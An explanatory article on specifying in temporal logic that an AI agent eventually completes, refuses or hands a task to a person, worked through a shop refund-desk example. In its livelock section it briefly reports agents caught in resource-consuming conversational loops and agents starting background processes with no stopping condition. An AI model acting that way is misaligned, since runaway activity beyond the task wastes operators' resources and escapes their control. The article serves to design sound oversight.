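# Specifying that an AI agent eventually finishes a task or hands it to a person

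## Promises about what eventually happens

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as calls to software tools, and sees their results. Anyone who gives an agent a task wants a promise that it will do nothing forbidden while working, and a second promise that eventually it will finish the task or a person will take over. Computer scientists call the second kind of promise a liveness property. In the 1970s and 1980s, they developed an exact notation for liveness properties of programs whose parts run at the same time, and this notation fits agents almost unchanged. The promises are harder to keep for agents than for those programs, because a language model decides at each step whether to continue.

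### The loop and the refund desk

The harness, ordinary code around the model, runs the agent in a loop. It sends the model the instructions and the history so far, and the model replies with either a tool request or a plain message. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the history and queries the model again. In OpenAI's coding agent, this cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting a tool (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Anthropic documents the same loop for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and warns that without a cap on turns or spending, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own.

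An agent's loop can end before its task is finished. Bolin points out that the final message may be a follow-up question. If a customer asks for a refund and the agent replies "which of the two items?", the loop has ended normally, but nobody has decided whether to give the refund. Promises about the work therefore have to be about the state of the task.

The example from here on is a shop's refund desk. An agent receives a refund request, looks up the order, and may then call a payment tool or send the request to a queue for staff. The request is always in one of seven states.

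| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| received | the request has arrived and the agent has not started | working |
| working | the model is choosing the next step | waiting for a tool, queued for staff, done, refused |
| waiting for a tool | the order database or the payment service has yet to answer | working |
| queued for staff | the case lies in the queue and no person has it | accepted by staff |
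| accepted by staff | an employee has taken the case and can act on it | done, refused |
| done | the customer has the money | nothing |
| refused | the shop has turned the request down and told the customer | nothing |

Done and refused are terminal states, which means nothing more happens to the request after it reaches one of them. Each state also includes any facts the requirements refer to. In this example, those are whether the agent has found the order and how many payments the shop has made.

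A run is one execution of the system, written as a sequence of states. An easy refund gives *received, working, waiting, working, waiting, working, done*, with one wait for the lookup and one for the payment. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every run as infinite, repeating the last state forever if the execution stops. This convention lets one definition cover both requests that end and requests that never do. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set.

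### Safety and liveness

The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from Lamport (1977), *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as a duplicate payment, and a liveness property states that something must happen. "Safety" is narrower here than in "AI safety". Lamport later traced the pair to Robert Floyd's 1967 method for proving that an ordinary program gives no wrong answer if it stops, and that it does stop. Both ideas needed a more general form because few programs with several processes are supposed to stop. An operating system that terminates, for example, is said to have crashed, as Owicki and Lamport (1982) note in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*. A refund desk should likewise stay open, even though each request should end.

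Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. Write $S^*$ for the finite sequences of states and $S^\omega$ for the infinite ones.

- $P$ is a safety property if every run that violates $P$ has a finite beginning $\alpha$ that is already beyond repair: for all $\beta \in S^\omega$, the run $\alpha\beta$ violates $P$.
- $P$ is a liveness property if no finite beginning is beyond repair: for every $\alpha \in S^*$ there is some $\beta \in S^\omega$ such that $\alpha\beta$ satisfies $P$.

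"The shop never pays the same refund twice" is a safety property, since the log of a violating run contains the second payment and nothing later can remove it. "The request is eventually done" is a liveness property. Suppose the log covers three days and ends in *waiting for a tool*. If the next states are *working* and *done*, the run satisfies the requirement. This is true however long the log is, so no finite log can refute "eventually", but a log that contains *done* confirms it. A finite log can refute a safety property but cannot confirm it, because a violation could still happen later.

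The definition lets the continuation $\beta$ be any sequence of states, including sequences that the shop's software could never produce. An operator who reads *refused* at the end of a log knows from the table above, not from the log, that *done* will not follow. Evidence against an "eventually" always includes some fact about how the system works. In *Liveness Requirements*, Alur and Tinelli (2020) describe the counterexample to a liveness property as a cycle in which the system can get stuck without reaching the goal. For the refund desk, *working, waiting, working, waiting* would be such a cycle if the design permits it to repeat forever. A monitor, a program that reads the run as it unfolds, has only the log as input, so it can report only that the promise is still open.

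Adding a deadline, such as "done within 48 hours", turns the promise into a safety property, because a violation is visible as soon as the deadline passes. It also brings the promise closer to what the customer wants. The weaker promise, without a deadline, is still useful because it rules out endless loops and can be proved without knowing how fast the model, the payment service or the staff are.

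### Why prohibitions are not enough

An agent that leaves every request in *received* never pays twice, never pays the wrong person and never pays without looking up the order. Rules like these only forbid actions, so an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. Idleness can still violate other safety properties, such as deadlines. Lamport's *The Part-Time Parliament* makes the same observation about an imaginary legislature whose members each keep a ledger of decrees. The ledgers must never contradict one another, but blank ledgers meet that requirement, so Lamport had to add another requirement that decrees eventually get passed.

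Designers of agent tests have also run into this problem. *τ-bench* (2024) tests agents on serving simulated retail and airline customers. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returns nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. In the refund desk example, this scoring would not distinguish a request that had reached *refused* from one still in *received*.

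The retail policy in *τ-bench*, which resembles what shops actually write, contains both kinds of rule. It prohibits the agent from changing an order without the customer's explicit confirmation, inventing information, or making more than one tool call at a time. Another rule is that the agent should transfer the customer to a human "if and only if" the request is outside what it can do. The "only if" half is another prohibition, on needless transfers, but the "if" half obliges the agent to act. Read as a promise about runs, the "if" half is the liveness property that a transfer follows whenever a request is out of scope.

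Requirements often mix the two kinds like this. Alpern and Schneider proved that the two can always be separated, because every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the construction can be described in words for any property $P$.

1. Let $\bar{P}$ be the set of runs whose every finite beginning could still grow into a run in $P$. This is a safety property, because a run outside $\bar{P}$ has a beginning beyond repair.
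2. Let $L$ contain all runs in $P$ and all runs outside $\bar{P}$. This is a liveness property. If a finite beginning can still grow into a run in $P$, that run is in $L$. If it cannot, then whatever follows lies outside $\bar{P}$, and so in $L$ again.
3. A run in both $\bar{P}$ and $L$ can only be in $P$.

For the property "the shop pays this approved refund exactly once", $\bar{P}$ is "at most once", because the beginnings that can still satisfy the property are those with no payment or one payment. $L$ contains the runs with exactly one payment and the runs with two or more, so it is "at least once". Engineers need both halves, and each requires a different argument. They prove the safety half by showing that every step preserves some condition, and the liveness half by finding a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of attempts left.

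### A notation for "always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. The first four operators in the table describe a single run from a given point in it. The last three describe the tree of all runs that could follow from a state, which branches because the model, the tools and the staff may each behave in more than one way.

| Formula | Meaning | On the refund desk |
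|---|---|---|
| G p | always: p holds now and at every later point | G (payments ≤ 1): the shop never pays twice |
| F p | eventually: p holds now or at some later point | F (done or refused): the request gets an outcome |
| X p | next: p holds at the next point | queued → X (queued or accepted): a queued case stays in the queue or goes to a person |
| p U q | until: q holds at some point, and p at every point before it | (payments = 0) U found: no money moves before the agent finds the order, and it does find it |
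| AG p | on every run from here, p always holds | AG (payments ≤ 1): no course of events leads to a second payment |
| AF p | on every run from here, p eventually holds | AF (done or refused): whatever the model and the tools do, an outcome comes |
| EF p | on at least one run from here, p eventually holds | EF accepted: a person can still get the case |

"Until" (U) combines a safety requirement with a liveness requirement, and Alpern and Schneider use it as their example of a property that is neither pure safety nor pure liveness. In the refund case, the safety requirement is that no payment precedes the lookup, and the liveness requirement is that the lookup eventually succeeds. U is too strong for someone who wants only the safety requirement, because the formula is violated when the order number does not exist and the lookup never succeeds.

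The operators can be nested, and service promises most often take the form G (p → F q), which means that every time p occurs, q eventually follows. This is called a response property. For the refund desk, it is G (received → F (done or refused or accepted)). Alur and Tinelli show why the formula needs the trigger p, using a controller for a one-track railway bridge as an example. "The west train gets onto the bridge again and again" is a bad requirement, and no controller can satisfy it, presumably because no controller can make trains arrive. "A waiting west train eventually gets a green signal" is at least the right kind of requirement for a controller.

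The formula AG EF accepted states that at every point of every run, some route to a person remains open. A design with a working "escalate" action at every step satisfies it even if the agent never chooses that action, so the formula doesn't guarantee human help. AF accepted is much stronger because it promises that a person does get the case. The decomposition theorem above is about sets of single runs, which cannot express EF properties. Manolios and Trefler later extended that linear-time account.

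### Deadlock and livelock

Work can get stuck in a deadlock or a livelock. In a deadlock, nobody can act. Suppose the staff software won't let anyone accept a case without the order record attached, but the agent attaches the record only after someone accepts. The request then stays in *queued for staff* forever. In a livelock, everybody keeps acting but the task gets no closer to finishing, as when the payment service keeps returning "try again later" and the agent keeps retrying. Owicki and Lamport classify absence of deadlock as a safety property, because a deadlock is an identifiable state, and absence of livelock as a liveness property. The branching operators also distinguish the two, since EF (done or refused) is false for a deadlocked request but may be true at every step of a livelocked one, where the next attempt could always succeed. Whether one ever succeeds depends on a fairness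 assumption, roughly that a step which keeps being possible eventually happens.

The textbook example of deadlock is Dijkstra's dining philosophers. Five people sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, they all wait for the right one. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on this problem. When all five players acted simultaneously without talking, 25% of runs ended in deadlock with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three other models in between. Players that chose at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. Three rounds of messages before each move reduced Gemini's rate from 90% to zero in 20 runs, but one round barely helped. A prompt telling even-numbered players to take the right fork first and odd-numbered players the left also reduced the rate to zero.

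The ranking means little because these models are no longer current and each condition had only 20 or 30 runs. The benchmark also uses "deadlock" loosely. A player holding one fork may put it down, so someone can still act, and the benchmark also counts runs that only reach the 30-step limit. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60% even when players took turns, largely by choosing to wait. Some of the counted deadlocks are therefore closer to cases where agents could move but did not. The ordering rule, the classical remedy for deadlock, had an effect on Gemini large enough to be meaningful despite these limitations.

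Several agents on a refund desk can get stuck in the same way when they share records. One locks the order and waits for the customer's account, while another has locked the account and is waiting for the order. Databases have long used such locks, but they hold them for milliseconds. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that such deadlocks become routine with agents, because agents may reason for minutes while holding a lock and read far more than they need.

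Livelock is harder to count, because someone has to judge whether activity amounts to progress. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a precondition that is visible in source code, namely a loop that can keep calling models or tools with no effective limit. Their analyser reported 74 such loops in 6,549 repositories of agent software, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, across 47 projects. In one of them, the harness keeps calling the model as long as its replies request a web search, and each round makes the history longer. The loop ends if the model stops requesting searches, but Hou and colleagues do not count this as a bound because the model's output controls it. They are right, since an exit that the model may take gives only EF done, meaning that some possible run finishes, while the operator wanted AF done, meaning that every run does.

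The 68 loops are places where a run could go on forever, not recorded cases of one doing so. The search also left out agents that circle without progress in ways the code does not reveal, so the count is not an upper limit. Evidence from agents in use is more limited, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system, found them prone to conversational loops that consumed resources. The agents also readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for stopping.

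## Stating that a task eventually ends

The simplest formula for "the refund gets done" is F done. On the log of a single request, it holds if the request reaches *done* at some point. But on the log of a whole refund desk, which handles many requests, it holds if even one request reaches *done*, including when all the others stay in *received* forever.

G (request → F done) requires that *done* eventually follows every request, where "request" means that a request is in *received*. The formula is adequate only if *done* refers to the same request. Suppose ten requests arrive and the desk then pays one of them. Every *received* in the log has a *done* after it, so the formula holds even though nine requests are unfinished. The operator therefore needs a separate copy of the formula for each request, and every formula below is about a single request.

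Even with that correction, a desk that pays everybody, including the customer whose shoes are three years old, satisfies G (request → F done). A desk that correctly refuses this customer violates the formula, because *done* is the only ending it allows. The formula also holds if the shop's web form is broken and no request ever arrives. Specialists call this vacuity, meaning that a formula passes because its trigger never occurs. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) note in *Bounded Loops* that commercial model checkers, which test a formula against every run of a design, now routinely look for vacuity.

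Since *done* and *refused* are both terminal, an agent that refuses every request on arrival satisfies G (request → F terminal). Whether a run satisfies the formula also depends on which states the designer counts as terminal. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) lists completed, cancelled, failed and rejected among the terminal states in A2A, a protocol through which agents delegate tasks to one another. With these states, a run in which every task fails satisfies the formula. A2A rightly treats "input-required" as a pause. If a designer counted it as terminal, the formula would hold even when the agent asks "which of the two items?" and nobody ever answers.

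AG (request → AF terminal) amounts to requiring G (request → F terminal) of every run the design allows. If endless activity could follow some request, the run consisting of the history up to that request and then that activity would violate the linear formula. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use the branching notation to check an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, and remark that a linear notation would have been enough for their examples. A design that retries a payment ten million times before refusing satisfies the formula, but an operator would still reject it because some customers would wait for years.

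AG EF done is true if *done* remains reachable at every point. It is false for any refund desk that can refuse a request, because nothing follows *refused*. AG EF terminal avoids this problem. But both formulas hold for a desk that never refuses and can retry a payment forever, because the next attempt could always succeed.

### Inevitable and merely possible endings

AG (request → AF terminal) requires every requested task to end eventually, while AG EF terminal requires only that an ending always remain possible. Lamport opens *Proving Possibility Properties* by asking why anyone would prove the weaker kind of statement, such as that a user can press q and that a q might then appear on the screen. In a note on the paper, he answers that such a proof gives no interesting information about a system but can reveal a mistake in its specification. For example, an engineer who specifies a cash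 machine does not specify the customer, but the mathematical model includes both. The model is wrong if nobody in it can press the button.

Possibility formulas are useful on the refund desk in the same way. EF request guards against vacuity because it fails if no request can arrive. AG (request → EF done) fails if the desk can only refuse requests because someone forgot to connect the payment tool. A design with this fault would still pass AG (request → AF terminal).

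Researchers on business processes have long treated possible completion as a central requirement. They call a workflow sound if every case can complete and every step is reachable, a notion that *Agentproof* (2026) compares with its own checks on agent workflows. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead prove that their graphs of agents stop. They explain that this choice is partly forced, because a failed step in their graphs can send work back to an earlier step and restore the attempts already used. For the standard mathematical models of workflows with such resets, an algorithm can decide whether a process always stops, but none can decide in general whether it is sound.

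Sometimes an action should be possible but not inevitable. One task in Nikolaou and colleagues' work is to check recent bank transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. AF (change password) would require a change every time, so their tool produces AG (check transactions → EF change password). This guarantee is weak because their model drops the conditions on branches and treats each branch as a free choice, so a plan that changes the password on some irrelevant condition would also pass.

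For incident tickets in a security team, they require inevitability but allow two endings:

AG (create ticket → AF (resolve or escalate))

A specification can require that an agent eventually finishes a task or hands it to a person, much as a database transaction eventually completes or rolls back (Computer Things, *Proving What's Possible*, 2026). In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a plan that opened a ticket and left it open for the day shift. The checker rejected the plan, which had no step that escalated the ticket to anyone, although a colleague might call leaving it open a handoff.

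### Thirty properties for a system of agents

Real tasks often have parts, and the parts can end without the whole task ending. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) covers both the whole task and its parts. A top-level host agent takes the user's request, works out what the user wants and looks up which agents and tools are available. It then splits the request into sub-tasks and arranges them in a dependency graph, so that each sub-task waits for the ones it depends on, called its "parents". The host invokes the sub-tasks, collects their results and replies to the user.

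Each sub-task starts in CREATED. If its parents haven't finished, it waits in AWAITING DEPENDENCY. It then moves to READY and on to IN PROGRESS, passing through DISPATCHING in between if an outside agent or tool will do the work. A sub-task that succeeds enters COMPLETED. If it fails, it enters FAILED, and the system may retry it (RETRY SCHEDULED) or switch to another agent or tool (FALLBACK SELECTED). If all recovery fails, the sub-task enters ERROR. The user or an outside agent can also cancel it (CANCELED).

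Allegrini and colleagues state 16 properties of the host (HP) and 14 of the sub-task lifecycle (TL). They label 12 of the 30 as liveness properties, including HP1, HP4, TL1 and TL5. Two others, HP13 and HP14, require outside agents and tools to respond eventually. The table lists eight properties in shortened notation. AX p means that p holds at the next point on every run.

| Property | Formula | Meaning |
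|---|---|---|
| HP1 | AG (request → AF reply) | every user prompt eventually gets a reply |
| HP4 | AG (plan built → for every sub-task i, AF invoke(i)) | the host eventually invokes every sub-task in the plan |
| HP10 | AG (invoke(i) → for every parent p of i, completed(p)) | the host invokes a sub-task only after its parents are complete |
| HP11 | AG (reply → for every sub-task i, was invoked(i)) | the host replies only after invoking every sub-task |
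| HP15 | EF reply | a reply is "always possible", according to the description |
| TL1 | AG (CREATED → AF (COMPLETED or ERROR or CANCELED)) | every sub-task eventually ends |
| TL5 | AG (AWAITING DEPENDENCY → AF not AWAITING DEPENDENCY) | no sub-task waits for its parents forever |
| TL9 | AG (ERROR → AX ERROR) | a sub-task in ERROR stays there |

Each of these properties is reasonable to want, but they conflict once a sub-task that others depend on fails permanently. Allegrini and colleagues describe them as interdependent guarantees and leave checking them against actual code to future work.

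### How one failed sub-task blocks the reply

Suppose the host splits a refund request into three sub-tasks: look up the order, pay the refund, and email a receipt. Each depends on the one before.

1. The request arrives and the host builds the plan. HP1 now requires a reply, and HP4 requires the host to invoke all three sub-tasks.
2. The order database is down. The lookup fails, its retries run out and there is no fallback, so it enters ERROR. TL9 keeps it there.
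3. HP10 lets the host invoke the payment only if the lookup is complete. ERROR does not count, because Allegrini and colleagues explain elsewhere that dependencies must reach a "terminal success state". The host can therefore never invoke the payment or the email, which violates HP4.
4. HP11 forbids any reply until the host has invoked all three. The host cannot even write "we could not find your order", so the reply required by HP1 never comes.

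Cancelling the payment and the email does not get the customer a reply. HP11 still blocks the reply because the host has not invoked either sub-task. The cancellations do satisfy TL1 and TL5, since both sub-tasks have ended and neither is still waiting, so all three sub-tasks have now ended as the lifecycle requires.

A system can have all these properties only if a sub-task that others depend on never ends in ERROR, and nobody can guarantee that for a database. The alternative is to replace the plan. The host in this framework can adjust its plans, but none of the 30 properties requires it to. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes a design with explicit rules for this, though it has not yet been implemented. Each version of a plan is fixed, and recovery proceeds from retries to a local repair and then to a new version.

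If HP10 and HP11 refer only to the current version of the plan, the host could ask the customer for a receipt instead of looking up the order, and then pay. HP4 as written still covers the old plan, so a new version that drops the email would violate it. If no alternative to the database exists, no new plan will work, and the host might keep replanning without progress. Wei's escalation rules are meant to prevent this "failure loop".

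HP15 should have exposed the problem, but its formula, EF reply, is too weak. It is true at the start if at least one run leads to a reply, and the run in which the lookup succeeds does. The formula for "always possible" is AG EF reply, which is false for this design because no reply is possible once the lookup is in ERROR and the host has no new plan. HP15 as written also adds almost nothing to HP1, which already implies it wherever a request can arrive. HP16, about building a plan, has the same mistake.

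### Adding a failure or a handoff

The conflict arises because "reply" covers both the answer the customer wanted and a message that something went wrong. HP11 sensibly prevents a premature answer, but it prevents the failure message too. Separating the two, and adding the handoff to staff, gives three revised properties:

- **HP1:** AG (request → AF (answer or failure notice or accepted by staff))
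- **HP4:** AG (plan built → for every sub-task i, AF (invoke(i) or CANCELED(i)))
- **HP11:** AG (answer → for every sub-task i, was invoked(i))

HP10 can stay as it is. When the lookup enters ERROR, the host cancels the payment and the email, then either sends a failure notice or puts the case in the staff queue. If it uses the queue, HP1 is satisfied only when an employee accepts the case. The harness needs code that takes these steps, since the formulas only describe the result.

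In Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, each step is a loop in which an agent makes attempts and a separate check evaluates them. The loop ends in one of five outcomes: DONE, HALT when the budget runs out, PAUSE when an approval is outstanding, KILLED when someone stops it, or ERROR when the check could not produce a result. The whole graph of steps is DONE only if every step is, and each of the other four outcomes also has a counterpart for the graph. If a step fails, later steps never start, but the whole run still ends in a named outcome.

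Bhardwaj and colleagues had to define these graph outcomes separately. A draft of their paper stated a theorem about graphs that report DONE without defining what that outcome meant for a graph. Operators should also be careful with PAUSE, which they list among the outcomes in which a loop "terminates", because a task that waits for an approval can wait forever. PAUSE is more like A2A's "input-required" than a completed handoff.

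### The reviewer who keeps rejecting

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) argue against requiring termination in *TraceFix*. Their tool checks the coordination rules that a language model writes for a group of agents, but it deliberately does not check liveness. They argue that such rules often contain loops that are legitimate business logic, such as a reviewer who may reject a draft indefinitely, so requiring guaranteed termination "would reject correct protocols". They add that checking for deadlock already covers the most dangerous coordination failures.

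The argument about the reviewer is a valid objection to AF done. If the reviewer may choose "approve" or "revise" in every round, then in one possible run the reviewer chooses "revise" forever, so AF done is false. A designer could make it true by forcing approval after the third round, but no journal would want to publish a bad paper because it had reached the round limit.

The weaker requirement, AG (request → AF (done or refused or accepted by a person)), does not force anyone to approve anything. A journal can meet this requirement by having an editor take over or turn the paper down after the third rejection, so the authors do not revise forever and the reviewer's standards stay the same. A design with no such exit still fails the requirement, which is what an operator worried about work that hangs should want.

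The exit has to end the whole task, though, because simply adding a limit to one agent's loop can turn a possible livelock into a deadlock. Two of Xia and colleagues' examples show this. In a survey-writing task, a data analyst quit after serving each researcher's first request. One researcher then received a "revise" verdict and asked for data again. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. In a software task, the reviewer left after three approvals, although developers could still come back after a failed test. In both cases the fix was to let the agent leave only after the others had reported that they were finished.

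The claim that deadlock checks cover the most dangerous failures is harder to assess. Xia and colleagues compared 15 tasks in two versions, one that had passed their checks and one that had not. Runs ended in deadlock or livelock 14.1% of the time with the checked version and 31.1% with the other. Deadlock checks clearly helped, but it is unclear how many of the remaining failures a liveness check would have prevented, because the figures don't separate deadlock from livelock and agents could depart at runtime from the order of steps that the checker had verified.

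"Done, refused or handed over" does not guarantee that the agent does the work, since an agent that sends every refund to staff satisfies it. Adding AG (request → EF done) excludes designs in which the agent can only hand over, but it still allows an agent that always chooses to. Meeting the requirement may also mean ending runs that were about to succeed, since a fourth draft might have been good. Nor does the requirement guarantee the customer an outcome, because *accepted by staff* is not a terminal state and an employee can take the case and leave it untouched. To guarantee an outcome, the shop needs a further requirement, G (accepted → F (done or refused)), which depends on the staff.

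## Stating that a person receives the task

When the refund agent cannot settle a request, it calls an "escalate" tool and the harness puts the case in a queue. A person may take the case a minute later, the next morning or never. A specification therefore has to define which event counts as the person receiving the case.

| Stage | What has happened | Who can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| requested | the agent has called the escalate tool | the agent |
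| queued | the case is in the staff queue | the harness |
| seen | an employee has opened the case | staff |
| accepted | an employee has taken it under their own name | staff |
| able to act | that employee has the case file, permission to pay or refuse, and time to do it | staff and the shop |

The refund desk's state *accepted by staff* requires both of the last two stages. An employee who clicks "take" and then finds that they lack permission to pay large refunds has not brought the case into that state. With "accepted" in this full sense, the promise is

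G (request → F (done or accepted by a person))

On a desk that may also turn requests down, "refused" joins the two acceptable outcomes.

Suppose the shop writes "queued" instead of "accepted" in the formula. The run *received, working, queued, queued, queued* and so on forever now satisfies it. The new promise is strictly weaker, because a case reaches an employee only through the queue. It is also much easier to prove, because the harness controls the queue and the promise would hold even if the shop had no staff. "Seen" is a little better, but it would still be satisfied by a case that four employees have opened and left for somebody else.

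A proof can make the same substitution unnoticed. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) considers agents that have halted and are not allowed to restart themselves. A registered person must sign a decision to resume, deny or recalibrate, and the signature also covers a record of the evidence. One theorem states that every persistent halt ends in a signed decision, though Fernandez excludes unreachable signing devices from the claim. The proof shows that the software can assemble the evidence in finite time, but it assumes that somebody with a key signs. It therefore establishes that the software will have a complete case ready for signature, which is roughly "queued".

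The design is more useful for defining "able to act". A registry determines who has authority, and the verifier rejects signatures made after a person has lost it. The evidence includes the cause of the halt and a hash of the agent's history. The history can't be recovered from the hash, so the person also needs the history itself to decide anything.

### Waiting states in A2A

The A2A protocol has states for a task that needs outside input. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that version 1.0, which froze in March 2026, has nine possible task states, and that two of them, INPUT_REQUIRED and AUTH_REQUIRED, count as "interrupted". According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, INPUT_REQUIRED means that the agent needs more user input to proceed, and AUTH_REQUIRED means that it needs authentication.

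Neither state is a handoff, because the task stays with the agent, which continues once the answer arrives. The question goes to a client program, which may itself be another agent. By default, the client's call returns as soon as the task reaches an interrupted state, and the client must then find a person. A client can also register a web address to which the agent posts updates. The receiving server has to acknowledge each update, but this confirms only that a machine received it. None of the nine states records that a person has seen a question or accepted a case, so an operator who wants to promise that a person will accept a case has to record acceptance separately.

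### How a car hands over to its driver

Vehicle regulators have had to define acceptance precisely. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The driver may look away from the road but must remain available to take over. The system asks the driver to take over by issuing a "transition demand", which the regulation sets rules for.

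1. The system monitors the driver before it needs them. A driver counts as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, have each confirmed it in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the system gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds it must issue a transition demand.
2. During a demand, the car keeps driving, and its displays stop showing anything unrelated to driving. After at most four seconds, the demand escalates. If the car is moving, it must by then include a warning that the driver can feel.
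3. The driver can take over by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Merely taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road.
4. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It brings the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on, and the car then stays there until somebody moves it manually. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start at once.

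The resulting promise is G (demand → F (driver in control or car at a standstill)). Stopping the car requires nothing from the driver, so the manufacturer can design for it without assuming that the driver is awake.

The ten seconds are a minimum for the driver's benefit, and the same clause sets no maximum. A separate clause limits the wait for events known in advance, such as the end of a permitted stretch of road, by requiring the demand early enough for the manoeuvre to stop the car before that point. For unexpected events such as roadworks, the car must issue the demand when it detects them. The manoeuvre ends in the best stop available, which may be in the car's own lane if it cannot reach a hard shoulder or another safer place.

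### What must hold around the handoff

The refund desk needs similar rules for the time before and after an employee takes a case. The first formula below uses W ("weak until"), which works like U except that the second event need never happen.

- **Nothing irreversible while waiting:** G (requested → (no irreversible step W (accepted or fallback)))
- **The case file survives:** G (accepted → the employee can open the complete file)
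- **Silence has a consequence:** G (queued → F (accepted or fallback))
- **Handoffs need a reason:** G (requested → a listed reason applies)

Under the first rule, the agent may keep looking up orders, but it may not pay, cancel or send a final refusal. If the agent made a payment call just before escalating and the payment service has not answered, an employee who sees no payment in the file may pay again. The file therefore has to list every action whose result is still unknown, along with the request, the order and the reason for the handoff. Allegrini and colleagues describe a related failure between agents, in which a specialist agent receives a task but passes the wrong parameters to its tool, and the chain of work stops. An employee who receives a garbled file can ask what it means, but the agent's run may already be over.

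The harness must be able to carry out the final fallback without a person. It can first forward an unanswered case to a second team, but that team may not answer either. For a refund, the harness could keep the payment blocked and tell the customer that the shop has not reached a decision and how to reopen the case. Paying automatically after four hours would also satisfy the formula, but it would encourage customers to send doubtful claims on busy days. The log should record fallbacks separately from acceptances, so that readers can tell a desk where every case times out from one where people accept every case.

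The last rule excludes an agent that sends every refund to staff without a reason. Listed reasons might be that the customer asked for a person, that a tool kept failing or that the request lies outside the policy. The harness can check the first two fairly easily, but the third depends on the agent's judgement, the quality of which has to be measured. The shop should also count handoffs separately from completed refunds. A limit such as "at most a fifth of requests" cannot be written as a formula about one request, because it concerns all the desk's requests.

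### Calling a person early enough

A handoff can satisfy every rule so far and still come too late for the employee to act. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh et al., 2014) shows how to calculate when to call a person. The method builds on reactive synthesis, in which an algorithm takes a specification of the form "assumptions → guarantees" and constructs a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) points out that if no such controller exists, ordinary synthesis only reports that the specification is unrealizable.

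Li and colleagues instead construct a controller that works alone until the environment starts to behave in a way that could make the controller fail, and then calls a person. They require the controller to decide when to call based only on what has already happened, and to keep the penalty assigned to calls as low as possible. It must call at least T steps before a possible failure, where T is the time the person needs to respond. It must also act correctly until the call and for T − 1 steps after it.

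Suppose the payment service permanently blocks a refund after five failed attempts, after which even staff can't pay it. Suppose also that staff need as long as two attempts take to step in, so T = 2.

1. The algorithm computes a *counterstrategy*, a way for the environment to force a failure whatever the controller does. Here the payment service fails every attempt.
2. It draws the counterstrategy as a graph, in this case with states for zero to five failures, and marks the states where failure has become unavoidable. One kind is a dead end, where the controller has no permitted move left. The other is a cycle in which the environment can hold the controller forever, so that something promised never happens.
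3. It removes the states from which a call would come too late, meaning those within T − 1 steps of failure. This removes the states with four and five failures.
4. It gives each remaining transition a cost and finds the cheapest set of transitions that cuts every path to failure, a standard problem called minimum cut. The cost is $p \cdot d / c$, where $d$ is the number of steps to the nearest failure, $c$ is the number of moves open to the environment and $p$ is a penalty that the designer chooses. With $p$ and $c$ constant, the cheapest cut here is the transition from two failures to three.
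5. During a run, a monitor watches for the transitions in the cut. It calls staff at the third failure, when two attempts remain.

The further from failure a person takes over, the greater the burden on them, because they have to stay in control for longer. So the algorithm does not call staff at the first failure, and if the second attempt succeeds, nobody hears about the case. For this reason, Bloem and colleagues find it interesting to compare real behaviour with a counterstrategy, though they add that calling a human is possible only in some settings.

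The method also warns of violations of "eventually" requirements, which a log alone can never prove. The monitor can do this because its designer had a model of the environment that shows where endless cycles begin. The model shows only that the environment *can* keep the controller in a cycle, but Li and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that it will. A payment service that keeps returning "try again later" may well recover, in which case calling a person was unnecessary. "As little as possible" also depends on their cost formula, which treats all of the environment's permitted moves as equally likely. That assumption fits an outage poorly, because one failed payment makes the next failure more likely.

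Their theorem has two further conditions. The counterstrategy must be the one that forces failure fastest, and every failure must lie at least T steps from the start. A refund that arrives with four failed attempts already on record violates the second condition, and no monitor can give staff enough warning. The paper's one worked example is small, with three cars on ten road squares and a one-step warning. The first car has to keep the second in view while the third may cut in between them. From the starting position, three combinations of moves by the other two cars trigger a call to the driver.

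They suggest that the monitor keep running and alert the driver when the controller could again meet the specification, so that control can return to the machine. On a refund desk, this kind of monitor fits naturally in the harness, because the harness's attempt counts and timers can be modeled with a small set of states, whereas nobody can list the states of a language model.

### The person as part of the environment

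The theorem covers behavior only until the person takes over. In the model of Li and colleagues, the driver's actions then replace the controller's and can be anything. The shop's software does not control the refund desk's employees, just as it does not control the payment service, so the specification has to treat them as part of the environment and state an assumption about them, such as G (queued → F accepted). The main promise then follows almost immediately, provided that the harness puts every unfinished request in the queue, and the hard part is whether the assumption is true.

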